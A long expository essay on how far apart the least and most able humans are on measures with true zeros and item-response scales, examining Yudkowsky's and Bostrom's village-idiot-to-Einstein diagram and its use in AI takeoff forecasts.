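# How far apart are the least and most able humans? Objective measures of cognitive ability and what they imply for AI forecasts

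## What does it mean to say that human ability is concentrated?

People differ in how much they can remember, how fast they learn and how hard a problem they can solve. Psychologists have measured these differences for more than a century, mostly by ranking people against one another. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) want to know how large the differences are in absolute terms, which a ranking doesn't show. If the least and most able people are close together on some wider scale of intelligence, an AI that matches the least able might soon surpass the most able. If they are far apart, that could take years or decades. The human range is the difference in performance between the least and most able people on a given measure, and the dispute is about how wide it is.

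The best-known picture of a narrow human range comes from *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. He drew two lines. The first runs from a "village idiot" on the left to Einstein on the right, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life, where people deal only with other people. The second has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein bunched together near the left, and continues far past them. The line has no units, but Yudkowsky describes the distance between the two humans as "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he allows Einstein at most some minor genetic tweaks.

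The philosopher Nick Bostrom redrew the line in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on machines that far exceed human intelligence. He wrote in the caption that building a machine as smart as a village idiot will almost certainly be harder, and take longer, than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human. In a passage beside it, Yudkowsky imagines AI crossing the gap "in the course of one month or some similarly short period". In a 2015 talk, quoted in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015), Bostrom said that after many years of hard work AI reaches the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot, "and a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", a celebrated physicist. Miles Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), draws a different point from the picture, which is that the gap between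 the village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

So the same drawing has been used to make claims about brains, about engineering and about what lies above Einstein, which is possible because its axis has no unit of performance. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that a single line is a simplification and that a profile in many dimensions would serve as well. But distances in many dimensions need units too. A single line also mixes how well a system does something with how many things it can do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, points out that narrow AI is ranked below humans on the line even where it outperforms them, because it can do only one task or a few.

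### Narrow range, headroom and short crossing

We distinguish three claims. The narrow-range claim is that people differ little in absolute terms. The headroom claim is that performance far above the best human is possible. The short-crossing claim is that it takes little development effort or time to get from an AI at the bottom of the human range to one above the top.

An early exchange over the diagram shows how easily people confuse them. Yudkowsky recalls that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw it at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky answered that the right of the scale belongs to things like a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet. That answer is about headroom, and Hofstadter could have accepted it and still held that Einstein was a long way from the village idiot.

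How much people differ at a task is separate from how far a machine could surpass the best of them. Almost any adult who knows noughts and crosses can play it without losing, and no machine can do better than that, so the human range is narrow and there is no headroom above it. In mental multiplication, some people struggle with two-digit numbers and a few can multiply very long ones, but a pocket calculator beats all of them by a margin far larger than the differences between them. That enormous headroom does not make the gap between the weakest and strongest people any smaller.

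The general case for headroom rests largely on hardware. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, likewise treats transistor speed as a lower bound on how fast physics allows thinking to be. It grants that a circuit that only recorded which neurons were firing would probably be too crude to do a brain's work. Speed is also only one part of ability. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought that machines might run into a wall of exponentially growing complexity, as human intelligence may too, and end up about as smart as people but with quicker access to knowledge. If Bengio is right, headroom is modest. How far apart people are below that limit is a separate question.

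The short-crossing claim depends on more than distance. Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

An AI system could take a long time to cross even a narrow range of human ability, because the time depends on optimization power and recalcitrance as well as distance. Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. If both stay constant while the system covers a distance D, the time it needs is D × recalcitrance / optimization power. Suppose Einstein stood ten times closer to the village idiot than Hofstadter thought, but each step between them took a hundred times more effort. With the same optimization power, the system would need ten times as long to cross this shorter distance as it would to cross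 Hofstadter's distance at the original recalcitrance.

A wide range of human ability also doesn't imply that AI will cross it slowly. Bostrom describes an AI that lacks a single key insight and leaps from below the human level to far above it once programmers find that insight. Another imaginary system in the book reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed, and masters the contents of the Library of Congress within weeks. Both could happen even if people differed widely in ability. Bostrom is more cautious in the text than in the caption, and concludes that we can't easily predict how hard it will be to improve the algorithms of the first roughly human-level AI. People who argue that AI will cross the human range quickly because it is narrow usually rely on the similarity of human brains. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, calls this inference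 superficially plausible, and it needs separate examination.

The diagram often appears in arguments about AI timelines and takeoff speed. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff speed is how fast AI then goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom keeps the two separate, since a person could expect human-level AI to be a long way off and still expect a very rapid takeoff once it arrives. He defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Takeoff begins when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information and tools of a developed country, and ends when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. The village idiot is below the starting point and Einstein is well below the end point, so even an exact figure for the human range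 would leave most of a takeoff unmeasured. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had misjudged how long AI would take to cross the human range.

### Why IQ cannot measure the width

The intelligence quotient (IQ) is the wrong measure of how wide the human range is, because it is based on how a person ranks against others. A test-taker first gets a raw score, such as the number of questions answered correctly. The test's publisher compares that score with those of a reference sample of about the same age, then converts the person's rank into a number on a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The SD is the usual unit of spread. In a normal distribution, about 68% of people are within one SD of the mean and about 95% are within two. An IQ of 130 means a better result than roughly 98% of the reference sample. An IQ of 160, four SDs above the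 mean, corresponds to about one person in 30,000.

All of this is information about rank. Two countries could use the same 60-question test and get very different spreads of scores. In one, the median person might answer 30 questions correctly and the person at the 98th percentile 33. In the other, they might answer 30 and 57. The difference is nine times as large in the second country, yet in both countries the two people would receive IQs of about 100 and 130. IQ scores cluster around 100 because the test's publisher chose a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, so the clustering isn't evidence that ability is concentrated.

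The ratio of two IQ scores does not show how many times more able one person is than another, because it depends on the arbitrary choice of 100 as the mean and 15 as the SD. In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's diagram, one commenter reasoned that a person four SDs above the mean has an IQ of 160 and is therefore 1.6 times as able as the median person, while someone two SDs below has an IQ of 70 and is 0.7 times as able. By the same arithmetic, the most able person alive, at somewhat over six SDs, would be about twice as able as the median, which would make the human range very narrow. Another participant replied that 15 points is not a difference in underlying performance. If the mean were 500 and the SD 100, the same person at four SDs would score 900 and appear 1.8 times as able as the median. With a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, the ratio would be four divided by zero.

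The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of such errors in 1946, when he sorted measurements by the comparisons their numbers allow. On an ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order has meaning. The runner in second place may have finished a second or an hour behind the winner. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, has equal steps but no true zero. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, as converting them to Fahrenheit (68 and 50) shows. A ratio scale, such as seconds, metres or problems solved, has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning.

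Strictly speaking, IQ is an ordinal measure, which means it only ranks people, even though its scores look like evenly spaced amounts of ability. Equal steps in IQ are equal steps along a bell curve, so going from 100 to 115 doesn't necessarily add as much ability as going from 145 to 160.

The general factor, or *g*, does not measure how far apart people are in ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is the statistical summary of what the tests have in common. Statisticians extract it from correlations, which stay the same when every score on a test is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. A strong general factor is still good evidence that the same people tend to score higher on vocabulary, puzzles and arithmetic.

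IQ is still useful, and for Bostrom its value comes from its links to practical outcomes. For example, people with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and do well in demanding jobs. But an IQ score loses its meaning outside the population in which those links were found. Bostrom argues that if a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do, because it might only have a set of tricks for solving test questions.

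The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) explains takeoff with an illustrative IQ scale on which rats score 10, chimpanzees 30, the village idiot 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200, and warns that IQ does not actually work like this. The scale puts the village idiot 30 points above the chimpanzee and 140 points below Einstein. This is roughly Hofstadter's picture, even though the FAQ takes a fast takeoff seriously.

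### Small compared with what?

Whether the range of human ability is small depends on what it is compared with. One comparison is with zero performance, which requires a ratio scale. Another is with the distance between humans and other animals, which requires a task that both can attempt. A third is with the best possible performance, which is known for noughts and crosses but not for physics. The range can also be measured by the effort needed to develop AI that crosses it, but that effort depends on the engineering rather than the people, and may change with each new method of building AI. In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, separates effort from performance for this reason, and acknowledges that it has no formal unit for effort.

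Much of the apparent disagreement about the diagram comes from comparing the human range with different things. Bostrom calls differences between people trivial compared with the difference between any human and a superintelligence, which he suggests might resemble the gap between a person and a beetle. AI Impacts concludes that the human range seems large relative to the space below it, and explicitly sets aside the space above. Both can be right. The fastest marathon runners need about two hours and slow ones six, and this threefold difference is large among runners but small compared with the difference in speed between any runner and an airliner.

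Even once we have a measure of ability, we can compare gaps by subtraction or by division, and the same data can give opposite results. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in an hour a chimpanzee solves 1 puzzle of some kind, a weak human 10 and the best human 50. By subtraction, the gap between the humans is 40 puzzles and the gap between the chimpanzee and the weak human is only 9, which supports Hofstadter's view. By division, the humans differ by a factor of 5 and the chimpanzee and the weak human by a factor of 10, which supports Yudkowsky's. If a line showing these abilities has no labelled scale, readers have to guess which kind of distance it shows.

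### Which people mark the ends?

The width of the human range also depends on who stands at its two ends, and this choice can matter more than everything else. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that human intelligence reaches down to about zero if one counts embryos or patients in a permanent vegetative state. The range within the species might then exceed the distance from any human to a superintelligence, so the book's claim holds only for a "normally functioning adult". AI Impacts also notes that some comatose people will fail at almost any cognitive task, but its impression is that people who cannot do a task at all are seldom isolated cases. Ability seems to vary continuously from complete incapacity to world-champion level. If so, there is no natural cutoff for excluding severe disability, and the width of the range depends on where one is drawn.

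Even with disability left out, the ratio between the most and least able people depends on the size of the group, because larger groups contain more extreme people. Take an ability measured on a ratio scale and normally distributed, with a mean of 100 units and an SD of 10. One person in a thousand is above about 131 units and one in a thousand is below about 69, a factor of 1.9. For one person in eight billion, roughly the world's population, the cut-offs are about 163 and 37, a factor of nearly 4.5. A profession that admitted nobody below 120 would range from 120 to 163 at most, a factor of less than 1.4. These three ratios come from the same distribution and differ only in which people are included. Real distributions may also have thicker or thinner tails than the normal distribution, and a wrong assumption about the tails would affect the ratio for everyone alive the most.

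The labels on the diagram don't define either end of the range. "Village idiot" is an insult that doesn't correspond to any percentile. Einstein is one person, famous for particular discoveries, and a measure built around those discoveries could make the gap arbitrarily wide. If the task is to be the first to discover general relativity, Einstein scores one and everyone else scores zero, including physicists who could follow every step of the theory when they first read it.

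## How far apart are people on measures with a true zero?

Seconds, centimetres and words have a true zero, so one can divide the best performance by the worst. David Wechsler, an American psychologist who later devised the intelligence tests that carry his name, did this for about ninety sets of measurements. He thought it was wrong to see the range of human abilities as "well nigh limitless", as it can seem when one compares the mathematics of an Einstein or the poetry of a Shakespeare with the abilities of average people, let alone a "moron or idiot". His book *The Range of Human Capacities* (Wechsler 1935, revised in 1952) begins with this contrast, and Yudkowsky drew almost the same one seventy years later.

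### Wechsler's ratios

Wechsler searched the literature for usable measurements of bodies, physiology and performance, in samples of about 200 people to nearly 100,000. He took the second and the 999th person in each thousand and divided the higher value by the lower. Leaving out the very first and last person was meant to limit the effect of errors at the extremes. He avoided the SD because very few of his data followed a normal curve. The psychologist William Stephenson, in a 1936 review of *The Range of Human Capacities*, quoted some of the results:

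| Trait | Higher value ÷ lower value |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Calcium in the blood | 1.26 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Carbon dioxide produced per minute | 1.54 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

Stephenson was struck by how small these ratios are, and that they grow as the trait becomes more complex. In an online discussion, *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen recalled the book as finding that the best and worst of a thousand people differ surprisingly often by a factor of two to three. Four of the eleven ratios above fit that summary. Six are below two, and all six describe the state of a body rather than something a person does. The other, from the substitution test, is above the range,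 and that test is the only task here that involves learning. The summary is about right for performance, but too high for most physiology.

Two of the entries, IQ and body temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have no true zero. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the temperature ratio would be below 1.01. In 1935, IQ usually meant mental age divided by actual age, and a person's mental age is only the age at which the average child performs as they do. The ratio of 2.30 for IQ is therefore not comparable with the 2.50 for card sorting.

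The cut-offs have problems too. A sample of 200 is too small to show directly where the second-lowest person in a thousand falls, because its lowest person represents five in a thousand. Even in the largest sample, 96,239 American soldiers, a recruiting rule may have distorted the lower end. Armies turn away very short men, and the shorter of the two soldiers in the height comparison measured 152.6 cm, almost exactly five feet.

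Wechsler looked for an explanation in a chapter titled "Natural Constants and the Limits of Human Variability". Some years earlier he had suggested that people differ at most by a factor of 2.718, the constant *e*, which is the base of natural logarithms. In the book he reported that the ratios cluster around 1.26, 1.59, 2.00 and 2.52, each 1.26 times the one before. Stephenson called the first idea a minor aberration and had doubts about the second. Geometry gives a simpler reason to expect similar ratios in body measurements. A body that is 1.26 times as large in every direction has 1.59 times the surface area and twice the volume, because area grows with the square of length and volume with the cube. That could not explain the ratios for card sorting. Gwern suspects that some combination of evolution and harmful mutations is responsible, but has yet to see a quantitative argument that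 produces a factor of two or three rather than ten.

### How much spread gives a threefold ratio?

If a trait is normally distributed with mean m and SD s, the second and the 999th person in a thousand are about three SDs from the mean, so

ratio ≈ (m + 3s) / (m − 3s)

The SD as a fraction of the mean is s/m = (ratio − 1) / (3 × (ratio + 1)). The SD is 11% of the mean for a ratio of 2, 17% for a ratio of 3, and only 27% for a ratio of 10. At 33%, the lower-scoring person scores zero and the ratio is infinite.

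Most of this increase comes from the bottom of the distribution. When the SD rises from 17% to 33% of the mean, the ratio of top to bottom goes from three to infinity, but the person at the top only goes from doing 1.5 times as well as the average person to doing twice as well. A large ratio of top to bottom can therefore mean that some people can hardly do the task at all, while the best are still fairly close to the average. The relevant part of the distribution for comparing an ordinary physicist with Einstein is the upper half.

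### Reaction times

Simple reaction time is how long a person takes to respond when something appears. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, tested 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 in Rotorua, New Zealand. In each of 120 trials, participants pressed a mouse button as fast as possible when a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The mean was 230.8 milliseconds and the SD was 26.8, which gives a ratio of 2.1. Subtracting the roughly 18 milliseconds that the monitor and mouse added to every response lowers the mean to 213 and raises the ratio to 2.2.

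The real distribution has a longer slow tail than the normal curve used in the formula. Eight participants, or more than five in a thousand, averaged over 350 milliseconds, whereas a normal curve would predict well under one in 100,000. Wechsler's cut-off at the slow end would therefore be above 350 milliseconds. The cut-off at the fast end is about 150, so the ratio is at least 2.3. Woods and colleagues also removed 19 people whose accuracy was poor for no known reason and 33 who responded inconsistently on another test, so the full range in Rotorua was probably somewhat wider.

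Other laboratories found far more spread. Woods and colleagues list an earlier study of 1,930 people with a mean of 328 milliseconds and an SD of 90, which gives a ratio of about 10. Another, of 900 people aged about 55, has a mean of 358 and an SD of 120, and the formula puts the fastest person below zero. Much of this spread probably comes from the equipment and the procedure, which add errors that look like differences between people. Computers can add up to 100 milliseconds to a response, and the other studies mostly used 20 trials and less practice. In a sample of 150 people, the ratio was 2.6 with a dedicated button box and 3.3 with a PC.

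Gwern also used reaction time to argue that the human range is narrow, and put it at 20 to 100 milliseconds for everyone. These figures are much too low. *Differential Functional Changes in Visual Performance during Acute Exposure to Microgravity Analogue*, a 2024 paper, reports typical means of 200 to 600 milliseconds and treats values below 100 as physiologically unreasonable, perhaps the result of anticipation or chance. The corrected range is threefold rather than fivefold, so it fits Gwern's argument better. Gwern's point that electronic circuits are far faster still holds, but it concerns how far machines could exceed people rather than how much people differ.

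Time can have more than one sensible zero. Woods and colleagues used a finger-tapping test to estimate how long each person needed just to press the button, and subtracted that from the reaction time. The remainder, the time needed to detect the bull's-eye, averaged 131 milliseconds with an SD of 30. The subtraction raises the ratio from 2.1 to 5.5, because it lowers the mean by 100 milliseconds and leaves the spread about as large as before. Part of that spread is error from combining two tests, so 5.5 is probably too high. Still, there is good reason to subtract movement time when studying perception, and doing so makes people look less alike.

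### Memory and vocabulary

Digit span is the longest string of digits a person can repeat after hearing or seeing it once. Repeating the string backwards also takes working memory, the ability to keep material in mind while doing something with it. *Visual Information Processing in Young and Older Adults* cites norms for backward span by Monaco and colleagues: 5.07 digits for people in their twenties, 4.15 in their sixties and 3.92 in their seventies. Gwern gave a typical backward span of about 4.5, which is about right, and an SD of less than one. Gwern called this range narrow, but with an SD of 0.8, people three SDs above and below the average would have spans of 6.9 and 2.1 digits, a ratio of 3.3. An SD of one would make the ratio five.

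*What Does the n-Back Task Measure as We Get Older?*, a study of about 530 adults, reports measured spreads, but it counts the strings people repeated correctly, not the digits in them. Young adults repeated an average of 8.1 strings forwards (SD 2.3) and 7.4 backwards (SD 2.1). In both cases, a score three SDs above the mean is about 12 times a score three SDs below it. Middle-aged adults repeated an average of 7.5 strings backwards (SD 2.5), so the score three SDs below the mean is zero and the ratio is undefined.

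These ratios are inflated for two reasons. First, someone who repeats no strings may still have some memory for digits. Suppose the test starts with three digits and has two strings of each length, as is common. Someone who repeats eight strings has reached six digits, and someone who repeats none may still be able to hold two. Converted to digits, the young adults' forward span averages about 6 with an SD of 1.15, and the ratio drops from 12 to 3.7. Second, the scores are noisy. When the middle-aged group retook the backward test, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.345. If everything that changed between the sittings was noise, the true SD is the observed one times the square root of 0.345, or about 1.5 strings. The ratio is then just under four, even without converting to digits. These corrections are rough, but a three- to fivefold range in digit span seems more believable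 than a twelvefold one.

All these people were untrained. Mnemonists practise until they can repeat hundreds of digits, at least twenty times as many as most people. Whether they belong in the comparison depends on what "capacity" means. Wechsler used it as a synonym for ability, but the psychologist Eric Turkheimer objects in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* that it suggests potential. The capacity of a car's boot is how many suitcases would fit, whereas an IQ test is like counting the suitcases already inside. If capacity means present ability, mnemonists belong in the comparison and the human range of digit span is enormous. None of the figures here directly measure capacity in the sense of potential.

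Vocabulary depends even more on what people have been exposed to. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Words Do We Know?*, tested 221,268 people online. Each session showed 67 words and 33 invented ones, and participants marked those they knew. The researchers subtracted the share of invented words marked from the share of real ones, to correct for guessing. Their full list had 61,800 lemmas, which are words without their inflected forms, so that "display" and "displayed" count once. They also grouped the lemmas into about 18,300 word families, in which "effort" and "effortless" count once. For native speakers of American English they estimated:

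| Age and unit | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | 95th ÷ 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, lemmas | 27,100 | 42,000 | 51,700 | 1.9 |
| 20, word families | 6,100 | 11,100 | 14,900 | 2.4 |
| 60, lemmas | 35,100 | 48,200 | 56,400 | 1.6 |
| 60, word families | 9,000 | 13,400 | 16,700 | 1.9 |

These percentiles are closer to the middle than Wechsler's cut-offs. A normal curve fitted to the 20-year-olds' lemma counts has an SD of about 7,500, so the two people in Wechsler's comparison would know about 19,600 and 64,400 lemmas. The second figure is more than the 61,800 on the list, and capping it there gives a ratio of 3.2. The same calculation for word families gives a ratio of about six. Both ratios are guesses about tails that the percentiles don't show, and people who read badly are unlikely to volunteer for an online vocabulary test.

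The test also set a low bar for knowing a word, since participants only had to recognize it. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that people can use fewer than half the words they understand.

Part of the difference in people's vocabularies reflects how much language they have encountered. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that a 20-year-old who gets all language from conversation has taken in about 234 million words, while one who reads 16 hours a day at 300 words a minute has taken in 2.1 billion, nine times as many. This also helps explain why vocabulary keeps growing with age. *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words* estimates that Catalan speakers know about 22,000 words at 18 and more than 28,000 at 75. Wechsler placed the peak of human ability between about 20 and 35. Backward digit span and reaction time fit that pattern (reaction times in Rotorua slowed by about half a millisecond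 a year), but vocabulary doesn't. A 60-year-old could therefore score below the average 20-year-old on one of these measures and well above on another.

Brysbaert and colleagues cite estimates of 220 to 300 words a minute for typical reading speed, with large differences between individuals. Because both figures describe a typical rate, their ratio of 1.4 doesn't measure the gap between the slowest and fastest readers. If all adults are counted, the ratio of fastest to slowest is infinite, because some adults cannot read and so have a speed of zero.

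### Does the choice of unit decide the answer?

Stephenson thought that Wechsler would have found very different ratios had he looked more widely. University College London gave about 400 applicants an intelligence test each year as part of its entrance examination. The second and 999th in a thousand scored 50 and 400, an eightfold difference. Scores in the general population would have been even further apart than among university applicants. With a wide enough group, Stephenson wrote, the ratio could rise into the hundreds, because it depends on what one takes as "units of amount".

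He added that a longer examination with more questions would increase the difference. That is true of the gap in marks, but if both students kept up their pace, doubling the time would double both scores and leave the ratio at eight. A time limit on each question affects the ratio more. Suppose students have 20 seconds per question, and one usually needs 15 seconds and another 30. The first gets nearly everything right and the second almost nothing, so their scores might differ by a factor of fifty, though one is only twice as fast as the other. The number of correct answers has a true zero and comes from the task itself, but the ratio still depends on where the examiner set the limit.

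Digit span shows even more clearly that the ratio between two people depends on what we count. Someone who can hold nine digits holds 1.8 times as many as someone who can hold five. But there are 100,000 different strings of five digits and a billion of nine, so if we count the strings each person could hold, the nine-digit memory is 10,000 times as large. Both ratios come from the same observations, and both counts start from zero.

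One reason to prefer digits is that they add up as lengths do. Two people who can each hold five digits can split a ten-digit number between them, just as two rods laid end to end are twice as long as one. The number of possible strings is multiplied instead, from 100,000 to ten billion. Information theory also favors digits, because it measures memory in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the contents, and each decimal digit is worth about 3.3 bits. Spans of five and nine digits are then about 17 and 30 bits, which still differ by a factor of 1.8. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* applies this approach to vocabulary, treating each known word as a certain amount of stored information.

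The number of digits a person can recall measures how much they can store, but not what they can do with it. If a step in an argument requires holding seven items in mind at once, a person who can hold only five can't complete it, and more time or a colleague with the same limit may not help. A small difference in storage can then determine whether someone solves a problem at all. So the gap between the least and most able people may be very different on a scale based on problem difficulty than on one based on digits recalled.

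Still, the choice of unit isn't completely free. Converting seconds per response into responses per second leaves the ratio unchanged. Counting word families instead of lemmas moves the ratio for 20-year-olds from 1.9 to 2.4, but reaching 100 would take a much stranger unit. The huge changes come from counting combinations or from setting a threshold that some people can't pass. Anyone who claims that the range is narrow or wide has to explain why such a unit does or doesn't fit the ability in question.

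### From milliseconds to Einstein

Elementary measures are the easiest to put on a ratio scale, but they may have little to do with what made Einstein exceptional. One way to check is to see how strongly they correlate with *g*, the general factor in mental tests. Vocabulary and digit span do correlate with it to some extent. *Intelligence across humans and machines* lists both among the subtests that make up the full-scale IQ on Wechsler's test, a common measure of *g*, so some of their correlation with IQ comes from being part of the IQ score.

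Reaction time is a cleaner check because it isn't part of such a test. Ian Deary, Geoff Der and Graeme Ford reported in 2001 that, among 900 Scots in their fifties, speed on a simple reaction task correlated at 0.31 with scores on a general intelligence test. The correlation was 0.49 for a choice reaction task, in which people had to pick the right one of four buttons. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 10% and 24%. Noise in the timing probably makes both correlations too low.

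If the correlation of 0.31 holds all the way up the scale, people four SDs above the mean in intelligence (an IQ of 160) would on average be 0.31 × 4, or about 1.2, SDs faster than the mean. With the SD from Rotorua, that is 33 milliseconds, or a reaction time of 198 milliseconds instead of 231. The two times differ by a factor of less than 1.2. But most of what separates people at an IQ of 160 from the average person doesn't show up in reaction times, so a narrow range on this measure is weak evidence for a narrow range of intelligence.

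People can differ little in each elementary ability and still differ widely in what they achieve. Gwern grants this for the number of scientific papers people publish, which may depend on several modest advantages multiplied together. According to Stephenson, Wechsler held that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this slight difference leads to vastly different output. He traced genius to a "rare ability to perceive new relationships".

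Stephenson thought this contradicted the rest of the book. If people differ little, there is no need to look for something special in the genius, and he thought the ability to see new relationships was among the most common human abilities. He believed vast numbers of people could have had the simple ideas of a Newton, a Freud or an Einstein. But he admitted this doesn't necessarily follow from Wechsler's data, and his own entrance examination had given a ratio of eight. He expected the small ratios to hold for bodies and physiology, but expected much larger ones as the measurements became more purely psychological.

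## How far apart are people when the difficulty of problems sets the scale?

The ratio between two students' exam scores depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the time limit. If the students get 40 and 5 answers right on a hard exam and 48 and 35 on an easy one, the ratio drops from 8 to 1.4. Item response theory avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person on the same scale.

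The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone developed a forerunner, absolute scaling, in 1925. If eight-year-olds and nine-year-olds answer the same questions, the method turns the share of each age group that passes a question into a position on a bell curve, measured in SDs from that group's average. If ability follows a bell curve at both ages, plotting one group's positions against the other's gives a straight line. The line's slope shows how the two groups' spreads compare, and its height shows how far apart their averages are. Linking each age to the next this way puts all of them on one scale. In 1928 Thurstone looked for a true zero by extrapolating down to the point where differences between children would disappear. Because the method assumes a bell curve, it can't show whether ability has that shape.

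### The Rasch model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model that doesn't need the bell curve. It uses odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. As *Relative Proficiency*, an online textbook chapter on test scores, explains, a 75% chance is the same as odds of 3 to 1. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is 0 for a 50% chance, about 1.1 for 75% and 2.2 for 90%, and it has no upper or lower limit. Rasch's model is then a single subtraction:

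log-odds of solving a problem = ability − difficulty

Someone with an ability of 2 has log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance, of solving a problem with a difficulty of 1. Someone with an ability of 5 has the same chance of solving a problem with a difficulty of 4.

With this model, testers can compare the difficulty of two problems without knowing how able the test-takers are. Suppose that for every person who solves only problem B, three people solve only problem A. If the model is right, this ratio will be about the same in a weak group and a strong one, and B is harder than A by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. No single problem is informative about both toddlers and physicists, but a chain of overlapping problems can place both on one scale. Real tests fit the model only roughly. Related models allow for lucky guesses or for problems that separate people more sharply than others, and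 researchers now use some of these models to compare AI systems.

The result is an interval scale. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the zero is arbitrary and "twice as able" has no meaning. Doubling every ability and difficulty does change the predictions, because odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. Differences between people are therefore meaningful, but only as differences in log-odds. The model would fit the same answers equally well if it were written with odds equal to ability divided by difficulty. Equal steps in log-odds need not be equal amounts of anything in the brain.

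### Children and adults in the same units

The Woodcock-Johnson tests, a widely used American set of cognitive and school tests, report ability in W points:

W = 500 + 9.1 × ability in log-odds

The average ten-year-old scores about 500. The multiplier is about 9.1, or exactly 20 divided by the natural logarithm of 9, which makes the odds come out as round numbers. A person who scores 10 points above a problem's difficulty has log-odds of solving it of 10 / 9.1, or about 1.1, which is odds of 3 to 1. At 20 points above, the odds are 9 to 1, and every further 10 points triples them.

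An anonymous spreadsheet, *WJ-IV W_score functions*, treats W points as a ratio scale, but the 500 is as arbitrary as the 100 of IQ.

McArdle, Ferrer-Caja and colleagues (2002), in *Comparative Longitudinal Structural Analyses of the Growth and Decline*, tested 1,193 Americans aged 2 to 95 at least twice. For the overall cognitive score, which averages seven abilities, the curve they fitted gives these averages:

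| Age | Average W score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 448 |
| 5 | 473 |
| 10 | 498 |
| 15 | 511 |
| 26 (peak) | 518 |
| 50 | 509 |
| 75 | 497 |

At the peak, age 26, the SD is 8.6 points after subtracting measurement error. If scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of people that age are within two SDs of the average, a range of 34 points. On any given problem, the odds of success for someone at the top of this range are about 44 times the odds for someone at the bottom.

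How many years of child development equal the 34-point adult range depends on the starting age. The average child just under seven scores 34 points below the peak, so the range equals all the growth from seven to 26, though most of that growth happens before 15. At the average rate between ages two and 19, 4.0 points a year, gaining 34 points takes between eight and nine years. Two-year-olds learn faster and gain that much in about four and a half years.

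Comparing adults with children also works only for adults below average. An adult two SDs below average scores like an average child of nearly 11, and one three SDs below scores like an average child of eight and a half. Adults well above average don't match any age, because the average person never reaches their level. In points, though, an adult three SDs above average is as far ahead of the average adult as the average adult is ahead of the average child of eight and a half.

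Other versions of the scale give similar comparisons with children, even when the range in points is different. The spreadsheet's curves for the 2014 edition of the tests give adults an SD of 10.5, so four SDs are 42 points rather than 34. Children's scores also grow more in that edition, and a score 42 points below the adult average is again typical of a child just under seven. For quantitative ability alone, McArdle and colleagues found an SD of 17.9, which makes four SDs 72 points, or odds of about 2,600 to 1. But children's scores also rise much faster on that ability, and the range again equals the growth from about age seven to the peak. People differ more in most single abilities than in the overall score, because their strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out in the average.

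The Stanford-Binet intelligence test has a similar scale, measured in change-sensitive scores. Ruf (2003), in *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities*, matches scores to ages and sample tasks. A score of 435 is average for a child of two years and three months, and the sample task is repeating a two-word sentence. The average at age five is 470, and the task is defining the word for a common fruit. The average at ten is 500, and the task is noticing that the continents in a picture are in the wrong place. The average at 16 is 510, and the task is a word problem about measuring water with pint cans. On average, children gain the first 35 points between these levels in less than three years, the next 30 in five, and the last 10 in more than six.

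### How good is the scale at the extremes?

The growth curves are smooth partly because the test's designers chose to make them so. LaForte, Dailey and McGrew (2025), in *WJ V Technical Abstract*, built the norms for the newest Woodcock-Johnson tests from 5,837 people. They expected each ability to rise to a single peak and then decline, and where the sample data conflicted with that shape, they adjusted the curves to preserve it. They also calculated separate SDs above and below the median, so the norms allow the two halves of the population to differ in spread.

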